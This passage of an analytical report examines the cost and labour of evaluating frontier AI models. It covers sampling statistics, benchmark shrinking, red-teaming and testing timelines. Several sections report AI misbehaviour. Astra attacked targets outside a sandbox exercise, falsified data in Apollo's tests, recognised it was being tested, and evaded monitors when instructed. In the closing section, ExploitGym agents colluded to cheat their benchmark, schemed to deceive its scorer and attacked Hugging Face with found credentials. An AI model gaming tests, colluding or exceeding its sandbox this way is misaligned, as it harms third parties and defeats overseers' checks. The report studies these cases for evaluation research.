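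Sharing results would reduce some of the duplication. Hugging Face points out that companies, academics and auditors often pay to run the same models on the same benchmarks, and it wants evaluators to publish full records in a common format. One group could then study another's results without repeating the runs. This works well for research on published benchmarks but helps less when an outsider wants to check a developer's claims about a new model, because someone independent still has to run the tests.

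Governments could fund outside evaluations directly or charge developers for them. A levy of 0.1% would raise $100,000 on a $100 million training run and $1 million on a $1 billion run. The levy would be proportional to training cost mainly because larger developers can afford to pay more. Outside evaluators might need the same amount of money for both models.

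## How many test runs a conclusion needs

Evaluation compute is the number of test runs multiplied by the compute that each run uses. In sampling theory, the number of runs needed depends on how precise the result has to be, how rare the behaviour is and how heavily people will use the model. The formulas have no term for training compute. Better statistical methods can reduce the number of runs, sometimes a hundredfold. But the largest reductions come when ranking models, and a ranking is rarely enough to decide whether a model is safe to release.

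### Precision

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample of all the questions it could have contained. If a model would get a proportion p of all those questions right, its score on n independent ones has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

and the score falls within about two standard errors of p 95% of the time. For a model that succeeds half the time, 400 questions give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, whether the model is small or large. Halving the error takes 1,600 questions.

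Smaller differences between models are harder to detect. In one of Miller's examples, an evaluator needs about 970 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap, even with no randomness in the answers. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such calculations, reanalyses a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

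The formula understates the error when questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong. Miller found that the correct standard error for DROP was three times the simple one, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions. The formula would probably also understate the error for a safety test with 10,000 prompts that reword the same 50 attacks.

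Models answer with some randomness, so an evaluator can also ask each question several times. This reduces the error that comes from random answers, but not the error that comes from the choice of questions. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of success on a question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With n questions and R runs in total, the square of the standard error is then

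1/(12n) + 1/(6R)

The table shows combinations that all give a standard error of 2.5 points.

| Attempts per question | Questions | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 267 | 534 |
| 4 | 200 | 800 |
| 8 | 167 | 1,336 |
| Unlimited | 134 | Unlimited |

People write the questions and the runs use compute, so this is an isoquant between labour and evaluation compute. It is curved rather than L-shaped because an evaluator can use half as many questions by doubling the runs, but at least 134 questions are needed however much compute is available. Measured as the reciprocal of the squared error, output is a CES function of questions and runs with ρ = −1, so its elasticity of substitution is 0.5. A different spread of difficulty would change the two fractions but not the elasticity.

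Evaluators can sometimes avoid repeated runs. If a model answers in a single token, they can read off the probability it assigned to the right answer, which is as good as asking the question an unlimited number of times. This doesn't work when the model reasons before it answers, as most frontier models now do.

### Rare failures and heavy use

Safety evaluators often want to show that a model almost never does something. If a behaviour occurs in a proportion p of runs, the chance of never seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n runs without the behaviour, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million such runs.

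How rare a failure has to be depends on how many queries the model gets. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a model with a failure rate of one in a million and a million queries a day will produce about one harmful output a day. With a billion queries a day, it would produce a thousand. To show that the average is below one a day at that volume, an evaluator would need three billion clean runs. A small, cheap model with a billion daily queries therefore needs a thousand times as many runs as a large, expensive one with a million, whereas a rule based on training compute would require more testing of the large one.

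The compute this takes depends mostly on the length of each run. Three million replies of 1,000 tokens would use about 0.007% of the compute used to train the model on 15 trillion tokens. Three million hacking attempts of 50 million tokens each would use more than three times the training compute, so direct testing can't rule out very rare failures on tasks of that length.

Training compute may still matter indirectly. A more capable model could do more harm each time it fails, which would justify a lower acceptable failure rate. But evaluation compute would stay in fixed proportion to training compute only if the acceptable failure rate fell in inverse proportion to training compute, and the statistics don't imply that it would.

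Proving that a model can do something dangerous takes far fewer runs, because one success may be enough. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that evaluators at the frontier should look for best-case performance, what an agent can do with enough resources to get around incidental failures. Such experiments are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times, and a few failures don't rule out the capability, since ten failed attempts are still compatible with a success rate of up to 26%.

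All these calculations assume that the test runs are a fair sample of real use, which is doubtful if a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

### Fewer questions

Test designers in education have long known that some questions reveal more than others. Item response theory, their standard method, gives each person an ability θ and each question two numbers, α and β. The probability of a correct answer is

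1/(1 + exp(−αθ + β))

A higher β makes the question harder, and a higher α makes success depend more sharply on ability. We learn little about a model's ability from a question that nearly every model gets right. As *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains, a question is most informative when its difficulty matches the model's ability.

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, applied this to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions. They took published results for 395 models and used three quarters of the models to estimate the numbers for each question. They then sorted the questions into 100 groups with similar numbers and chose one question from each. For the remaining models, they estimated scores by combining the answers to those 100 questions with predictions for the other questions. The estimates were off by less than 2 points on average.

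Random sampling, without item response theory, would have achieved most of this 140-fold saving. By the standard-error formula, a simple random sample of 100 questions would be off by about 4 points on average, and a sample of 400 by about 2. Using item response theory therefore saved about 300 questions. The other 13,600 would be needed only for an error well below 2 points.

Perlitz and colleagues had already found similar waste in HELM. Their Flash-HELM procedure gives each new model a small test first, and a thorough one only if the model seems to rank near the top. This cut compute by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking. Evaluators could safely drop examples, but dropping whole kinds of test made the ranking much less reliable. Even the full benchmark couldn't reliably identify the best model.

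Those results come from short questions and from models much weaker than today's. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough*, compared methods on a more varied set of 70 benchmarks. On 44 text benchmarks, scores from a random tenth of the questions were off by 3.2 points on average, which beat some of the elaborate methods. But random sampling occasionally produces a large error. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so an unusually easy sample makes all of them look better, and testing more models doesn't average this out. Ling and colleagues therefore draw many random samples, run a few cheap models, and keep the sample that best matches those models' results on a larger pool of questions. This reduced the average error to 2.7 points.

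On ten agent benchmarks, the errors were larger, at 5.5 points with a random tenth of the tasks and 4.8 with the improved method. This is probably partly because agent benchmarks are small, and a tenth of a 50-task benchmark is five tasks.

Evaluators can also skip entire benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model account for most of the variation in scores. From a model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks, they could predict its other scores with a median error of 3.9 points. The median error was 4.8 points for 27 newly released models, using only results from before each release. The public scores came from tests run under different conditions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution that a benchmark with a predictable score may still be worth running, because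 it can show where a model fails.

Choosing harder questions can also make a test more efficient. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) narrowed 15,567 science questions to the 1,260 that OpenAI's o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong at low reasoning effort and right at high effort. The gap between GPT-5's scores at high and low effort was 3 points on the full set and 12 on the subset. The number of questions needed to detect a gap falls with the square of its size, so a gap four times as large needs about a sixteenth of the questions. The subset has about a twelfth, so it should separate the two settings slightly better than the full set. However, it measures the benefit of extra reasoning rather than general knowledge of science.

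For agents, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* recommends keeping only the tasks that earlier agents passed 30% to 70% of the time. This removes 44% to 70% of the tasks, a reduction by a factor of about 1.8 to 3.3. Hugging Face puts the reduction at a factor of 2 to 3.5, far below the 100 to 200 for short questions. The reduction is smaller for agents because there are fewer tasks to remove, and each remaining task still takes a full attempt with many steps.

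### Why rankings aren't enough

The filter for agent tasks preserves rankings much better than scores. In tests on new agents, scaffolds and dates, the best selection methods kept a rank correlation of 0.90 to 0.96, but the share of score variation they could predict fell from 90% to as little as 54%. The shared errors that Ling and colleagues describe may partly explain this, because a sample that raises every score by ten points leaves the order unchanged.

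A customer choosing between two models may only need to know which one ranks higher, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it can do a dangerous task. A ranking doesn't show this, because all of the ranked models could be above the danger threshold, or none of them.

The filter also removes every task that no earlier agent could do, which is where a new dangerous ability would first appear. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* is about leaderboards and recommends returning to the full benchmark at major capability transitions, which is also when a safety evaluation matters most.

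Other methods also rely on results from earlier models. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) reduced prediction errors with a fairly simple regression, except when they had results from very few models. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that a rapid gain in ability could make their estimates less accurate.

### Tests that train models

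Hugging Face finds no general way to shrink tests in which the agent has to train models. These tests already have few tasks, and most of the compute goes into the training. Stopping a training run early can change the result, because a design that is behind after one hour may be ahead after twelve.

Doing the training in advance can help. NAS-Bench-101, a benchmark for methods that search for better neural network designs, provides a table of results for candidate designs that took more than 100 years of chip time to train. Researchers can look up a design's performance instead of training it, but only if the design is already in the table. An evaluator who wants to know whether an AI system can invent a better training method has to let it try methods that nobody has run.

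### Forecasting rare behaviour

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures across many queries from a much smaller test. For each query, they estimate an elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so they forecast how high the top probabilities will rise as the number of queries grows.

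Jones and colleagues' method relies on extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Let Q(n) be the threshold such that only one query in n has a higher elicitation probability. They assume that, for large n, −log(−log Q(n)) rises linearly with log n. They fit the line to the ten test queries with the highest elicitation probabilities and extend it to larger n.

On this assumption, every tenfold increase in n divides the logarithm of Q by the same factor. If the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10^−3, the exponent has halved, and it should halve again with each further tenfold increase. That gives about 3% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 18% for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer could run 1,000 queries, see no failures, and still have a warning that failures are likely soon after release.

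Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 72% across all the test sizes they tried, some as small as 100 queries. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest.

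The forecasts can fail if the ten riskiest queries are unusual, or if the test is too small to include the kind that causes the worst failures. They also assume that real users send the same kinds of query as the test, but attackers adapt their queries. The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, and a developer with billions of queries a day would have to extrapolate much further.

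Elicitation probabilities are also difficult to measure. Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling answers. But a real answer could give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment that also counted differently worded answers, they had to sample 100 to 500 answers per query.

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of test runs needed with importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activations to make it more willing to give harmful answers, sample its answers, and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to write it relative to the altered one. If the altered model writes an answer 1,000 times as often as the original, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. On small open models, this method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers,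 and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

The method needs access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of closed models usually lack. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason first. They found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, it rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be of little use in predicting the probability for another, so evaluators have to spread their runs over many wordings.

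Developers could save much more if they could predict a large model's abilities from smaller models trained in the same way. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains part of the difficulty. A model's error in predicting text falls fairly smoothly with training compute, but converting that error into accuracy on a multiple-choice test takes several mathematical steps, which weaken the relationship with compute. The explanation uses results from whole families of models, including the large ones, whereas a useful forecast would have to identify a sudden improvement well before it happened. The predictions by Zeng and Papailiopoulos avoid this problem only because they start from a finished model's scores on a few benchmarks.

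### The case for more runs

These methods reduce the number of runs, but measuring reliability requires more. Hugging Face cites a result from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark for agents, where success fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight runs. If every task had a 60% chance of success each time, the eight-run rate would have been under 2%. The agent must have succeeded at some tasks almost every time and at others only occasionally, which a single run can't show.

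The same arithmetic matters more for safety because a safeguard has to work every time. If a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting an answer. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The model complied with 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers to each. Sampling more answers also changed which of two models looked safer.

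Hugging Face estimates that running the original Holistic Agent Leaderboard study eight times would raise its cost from about $40,000 to about $320,000. That would be a poor use of money for measuring average ability. In Miller's example, eight attempts per question instead of one reduce the standard error by about 35%, while eight times as many questions would reduce it by 65%. But new questions can't show whether an agent does the same task reliably, and they have to be written. The leaderboard has paused its evaluations of new models to work on reliability.

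### What replaces the runs

For a single model, the compute these methods save ranges from 200-fold on short questions to almost nothing on tests that involve training, so its evaluation compute depends mainly on what the developer wants to conclude. A defender of fixed proportions could treat each method as a reduction in b, the evaluation compute that one unit of output requires, but that would work only if the methods saved about the same amount on every test.

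The substitutes for more test runs have their own requirements. Maia Polo and colleagues could choose their 100 questions only because other people had already run the full test on hundreds of models. Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights and a way to make the model misbehave. Extreme-value forecasts require an assumption about the riskiest queries, and only a much larger test could check that assumption.

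Forecasts also give weaker assurance than direct testing. Three million runs without a failure support a 95% upper limit on the failure rate, with no assumption about how risk varies between queries. A forecast from 1,000 queries can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. That may be accurate enough to decide where to add a safeguard, but probably not to claim that a catastrophic failure is less likely than one in a million.

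## Red-teaming labour, automation and calendar time

People write the tests, attack the safeguards and interpret the results, and they need time with the model. If evaluation needed its inputs in fixed proportions, this labour would have to grow in proportion to training compute. The public figures on red-teaming are too patchy to show whether it has. There is better evidence that compute has replaced much of this labour, especially in running tests, searching for weaknesses and grading answers. Compute is a poorer substitute for people in deciding what to test and whether a result is meaningful, and there is a limit to how much it can shorten an evaluation.

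### What developers report

The table combines figures from system cards, press reports, research on outside access and the Future of Life Institute's late-2025 comparison of companies. A question mark means that the table lacks a figure, though the company may have published one.

| System | Outside red-teamers | Hours | Outside organisations | Outside access before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
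| GPT-4 (2023) | more than 50 | ? | at least 1 | up to 6 months |
| GPT-4o (2024) | more than 100 | ? | at least 2 | almost 4 months, in stages |
| ChatGPT agent (2025) | 16 in one campaign | 40 | ? | ? |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | ? | ? | several, unnamed | 3 to 5 weeks at most |
| GPT-5 (2025) | more than 400 | more than 9,000 | 9 | 2 to 3 weeks at most |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | ? | ? | at least 2 | about 1 week |
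| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | ? | ? | at least 3 | 3 days for one of them |

OpenAI's count of outside testers rose about eightfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, in roughly two and a half years. If training compute had followed the frontier trend of fivefold growth a year, it would have risen almost fiftyfold, which would suggest that labour grew much more slowly. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-5's training compute, but Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that it was probably lower than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year.

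The counts also cover different kinds of work. GPT-4o's testers spoke 45 languages between them, and many were testing a new voice mode. OpenAI lists 65 people in the last of four phases, which involved spoken conversations with near-final versions through a phone app. OpenAI needed them because the model could talk, which has little to do with how much compute went into training it. Their access continued after the text version's release in May 2024.

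Headcount is a poor measure of effort. GPT-5's figures work out at about 22 hours per tester. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI gave 16 testers with doctorates 40 hours, which could mean 40 hours each (640 in total) or 40 hours shared between them (2.5 each). The counts also leave out a company's own staff, so a company that hired its red-teamers as employees would appear to use less labour.

The figures can't show a trend across the industry because the table has no 2026 model from Anthropic or Google and no hours for Astra. A test for fixed proportions would need the hours spent on each kind of work for several models, along with each model's training compute. On the current data, labour per unit of training compute could have risen or fallen.

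### People and automated attackers

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compared manual and automated attacks using data on about 214,000 attempts by 1,674 users of an online platform with 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. The gap probably overstates the benefit of automation, because only about 5% of users automated their attacks and they may have been more skilled than the rest. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand did so about five times faster than those who succeeded with automation.

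*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 published defences. Automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In a separate competition, more than 500 people together beat every defence they faced. This suggests that a large and varied group finds weaknesses that software can miss. It doesn't show that one person is better than one automated attacker, because the competition had far more labour than a typical red team.

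Anthropic has relied on such groups to test its safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the flaws they find. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on a whole set of forbidden questions. In a public test of a later version, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours, and one of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $55,000, about $15 per hour of effort.

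In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of developing a red-teaming method, which it expects to involve significant automation, that surpasses the combined contributions of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty. The company calls this a public target rather than a firm commitment and says it will grade its own progress. If it succeeds, compute will have replaced thousands of hours of labour on one important task. People will still be needed to check the claim, since the obvious test is whether outsiders can find flaws that the automated method missed.

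OpenAI already uses automated attackers in both training and testing. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes GPT-Red, a system that generates attacks on OpenAI's models. A model trained against one attacker may have learned to resist only the kinds of attack that attacker generates. To check for this, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed tests from an attacker it hadn't used in training.

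Outside attacks seem to have been harder for Astra to resist than OpenAI's own. Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks on OpenAI's automated test of prompt injection, which hides instructions in a document or web page to redirect the model. At that rate, an attacker with 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 3% of the time. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its online competition and estimated a success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts. The two tests used different scenarios, so the comparison is rough. The attack success rate on Gray Swan's test was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

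Once people have found an attack, software can repeat it on every later model with hardly any extra labour. But old attacks become less useful as models improve, so testers also need new ones. OpenAI, for example, dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models do almost perfectly on them.

### Automated audits

An alignment audit looks for hidden aims or bad tendencies in the model itself. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not.

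Bricken, Wang and colleagues later gave the same problem to an AI agent, in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). A single investigation found the objective 13% of the time. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations, the success rate rose to 42%, so extra compute improved the results without more human investigators. The agents still did worse than the four human teams, though four teams are too few for a reliable comparison.

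Repetition alone could account for much of the gain. If four independent investigations each have a 13% chance of success, at least one will succeed about 43% of the time. But an auditor who doesn't know the answer must work out which report is right. The researchers in this experiment could check because they had planted the objective themselves.

By 2026 developers and governments were using automation on a much larger scale to audit real models. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to earlier coding agents and simulated how Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would have continued each one. A monitoring model then checked the continuations for bad behaviour and flagged 34 of Astra's as serious, compared with 73 of Sol's. Reading all the continuations from both models, at five minutes each, would have taken a person about 9,000 hours, as much time as GPT-5's entire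 outside red-teaming effort.

### What agents can take over

Evaluation also involves ordinary research work, such as writing code and fixing failed runs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how much of the company's research its agents now do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The same rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

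Researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the mix of tasks changed over the period, which could explain part of the improvement.

Agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code to run models and serve them to users. Neither figure is for safety evaluation, but watching hundreds of test runs for crashes is similar to the first job, and building the software to run a new kind of test is closer to the second. If the similarity holds, agents would save evaluators more time on repeating an existing test than on building a new one.

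People also have to stay available while the agents work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in earlier OpenAI data from January to July, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI's researchers nevertheless seem willing to trade staff for compute. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. That would be a very bad trade if research needed people and compute in fixed proportions. The question was hypothetical, but actual use also points to flexible proportions, since agent runtime per researcher had risen elevenfold, to the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day.

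Automation hasn't reduced human work on safety at OpenAI. EconoTimes reports that contributions to safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose 77% between January and September. OpenAI attributes the rise to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of a security incident in July. Training compute growing fivefold a year would almost triple over the same eight months. The 77% figure covers much more than evaluation, and OpenAI describes it as a guide to where researchers directed their effort, not a full count of their hours.

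*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself says "humans are still central to AI development". The interviewed researchers criticised the agents' judgement about research, but one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in coming up with ideas.

### Work that still needs people

Somebody has to decide which dangers to look for. For Astra, AISI built a new test based on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source software projects. The test put Astra in a simulated cybersecurity exercise where internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Other AI models simulated the environment, so the runs needed little labour, but running the older tests more often would not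 have led anyone to check for this behaviour.

Interpreting the results was harder because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI couldn't tell whether this affected its behaviour. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly identifies as fake, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the system card.

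Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a similar problem. In one of its tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. The usual formula gives this 0.17% rate a standard error of about 0.04 percentage points, so the estimate is precise. Yet Apollo said the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Apollo had had little time, and Astra showed awareness of being tested in about half of the samples across Apollo's tests at the highest reasoning setting. More runs would have made the estimate more precise without solving either problem.

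Errors in the tests are another reason to keep people involved. OpenAI tested how well monitoring models could spot certain behaviour in Astra's written reasoning. When staff read the transcripts from one test, they found that most of the apparent misses were disagreements between the monitor and the grader. OpenAI also corrected Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publishing them because it had configured the test wrongly. Extra runs with the same grader or settings would have repeated these mistakes.

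Evaluators also time people on the tasks to get human baselines. A language model can estimate these times, but someone then has to check the estimates against how long real people take.

Better models may take over more of this work, including some of the judgement, but evaluators would then need grounds for trusting the judging model. Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors when OpenAI instructed it to try. A company could use a different model as the judge, but if the two had similar training, they might miss the same problems. For now, some human checking seems necessary even where AI does most of the reading, although the amount needn't grow in proportion to anything.

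### Two estimates of substitution

Economists can also estimate how well compute replaces labour by looking at what companies buy. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, does this for AI research at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024. In the basic version, the elasticity of substitution, σ, is the slope in

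ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, and companies bought far more of it per employee. The estimated σ is 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes. At that elasticity, if wages double relative to the price of compute, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee.

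The second version divides research compute by training compute, so it counts large experiments instead of operations. This gives an estimate for σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is consistent with zero, the Leontief value.

The estimates differ because the price of an operation fell while the price of a large experiment rose faster than wages. In both versions, wages took up a falling share of spending and compute a growing share. That shift implies that companies were substituting compute for labour if compute was getting cheaper, but that they found experiments hard to replace if experiments were getting more expensive.

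The second estimate relies on a very strong assumption, that every company spent a third as much on research compute as on training in every year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they used the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of experiments constant and puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the regression mainly shows whether headcount responded to relative prices at a given level of training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

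The first version has problems too. Adding training compute to the regression completely changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if that version were correct. Both versions rely on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job postings and similar sources.

Neither estimate transfers easily to evaluation, which involves far fewer training runs than the search for better algorithms. The data also end before AI agents did much research, and Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed no labour in the period the data cover.

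The choice of unit matters just as much for evaluation, though. Each operation gets cheaper as chips improve, but the longest tasks need many more tokens every year. At Epoch AI's and AISI's growth rates, one run of such a task gets about 2.3 to 4 times more expensive each year. An economist studying one company's purchases could therefore conclude that evaluators replace labour with cheap compute if the unit is an operation, or that they keep paying for runs they can't do without if the unit is a run.

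### From months to days

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing people familiar with the process, that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

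Both sides could be right. Automation can cut the time needed to run and grade tests from weeks to a few days. It helps less with discoveries that depend on people using a model for weeks and gradually learning what it can do. OpenAI's reply would be more convincing if it had shown that its shorter tests found the same problems as the longer ones.

Testing periods still vary widely. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that some outside evaluators get no access before release, while others get more than 20 business days. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as the minimum appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning for only two of those days.

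Longer outside testing doesn't necessarily give the public more information. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI reported giving an outside evaluator more than five weeks with Grok 4, longer than OpenAI gave for GPT-5 or Google for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But xAI didn't name its evaluators and launched the model without a system card. OpenAI named nine organisations that had tested GPT-5, although it finished the outside tests only after deploying the model widely inside the company.

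According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can use existing benchmarks and basic red-teaming to find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new methods, build a scaffold suited to the model or repeat tests that failed. The analysis assumes a constant number of staff, so a longer period also means more hours of expert work. It therefore can't show whether twice as many people could do the same job in half the time.

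### What can run in parallel

Calendar time is an input in its own right because evaluators have to do some steps in order. Computer scientists use a simple formula for this, known as Amdahl's law:

total time = S + P/n

Here S is the time taken by steps that must happen one after another, P is the time the remaining work would take with the usual resources, and n is the evaluator's resources as a multiple of the usual amount. In an invented example, building a scaffold, fixing early failures and interpreting the results take 12 days in total, and running the tests takes 24 days on the usual chips.

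| Chips compared with usual | Days running tests | Total days |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 24 | 36 |
| 2x | 12 | 24 |
| 4x | 6 | 18 |
| 24x | 1 | 13 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 12 |

An evaluator with 20 days can finish by using three times the usual number of chips. Extra chips don't shorten the 12 days, however, so an evaluator with only 10 days can't finish with any number of chips. Training compute doesn't appear in the formula, although a more capable model may take longer to understand.

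Separate attempts at a task can run at the same time, and so can tests for different dangers. Grading and reading transcripts are also easy to divide among more people, provided they already know the work. Diagnosing a strange result is harder to divide because each experiment depends on what the last one showed. Safeguard testing also happens in sequence, as red-teamers find a flaw, the developer fixes it, and the red-teamers try again. Each round adds to S.

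A single long attempt also takes time, because a model writes its tokens one after another. At 50 tokens a second, a million tokens take five and a half hours. If a test uses a billion tokens and the model writes 2% of them itself, one attempt takes more than four and a half days, which is longer than Apollo had with Astra. Extra chips would allow more attempts at once, but they wouldn't make each attempt much shorter. As tasks get longer, time could become a more serious limit than cost.

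Deeper access can save both time and runs. Answer probabilities reduce the need for repeated runs, and evaluators may also get to read a model's written reasoning, which Charnock and colleagues note can help to show whether the model failed a task or chose not to do it. Providing this access takes up the time of the developer's staff, who have to set up safeguards against leaks and deal with the evaluators, and who are often busiest just before a release.

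Evaluators can shorten the final period most by preparing earlier. They can write tasks, time experts on them and build scaffolds with an older model, then start the tests as soon as the new one arrives. This is presumably how Apollo managed tens of thousands of runs in three days. But tests written in advance cover only the dangers people already expected. Early access to unfinished versions helps with this. OpenAI gave some outside evaluators unfinished versions of GPT-5 as well as near-final ones. A model can change a lot before release, so evaluators still need enough time at the end to check that their findings hold for the released version.

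## Incidents and reviews in which compute was not the constraint

In 2026, several evaluations at companies with plenty of compute went wrong or failed to support a firm conclusion. These evaluations lacked secure isolation, information about the model, or a test that measured the right thing. In one case, running more agents made the problem worse.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models attack software through a specified flaw. An agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a flag, a piece of protected data. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it from the others. But all the agents installed software through the same internal package server, which wasn't designed to keep its users apart.

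Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw didn't allow an attack. Agents with these tasks looked for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents on the package server. On 8 July one of them started a message board there. By 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

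The agents quickly worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, which gave them the answer to every task. They wrongly believed the scoring software would also check how they had obtained a flag, so they began joint projects to deceive it. These projects led to an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents joined the attack, and they seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked, rather than to steal answers. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary of the investigation that one agent found login credentials for the site and designed a malicious upload that made a server share unrelated files. Within hours, hundreds of agents were using it.

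OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were attacking the site, according to *Fortune* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype the company never intended to release. A rule requiring a certain amount of testing before release would not have applied to that model.

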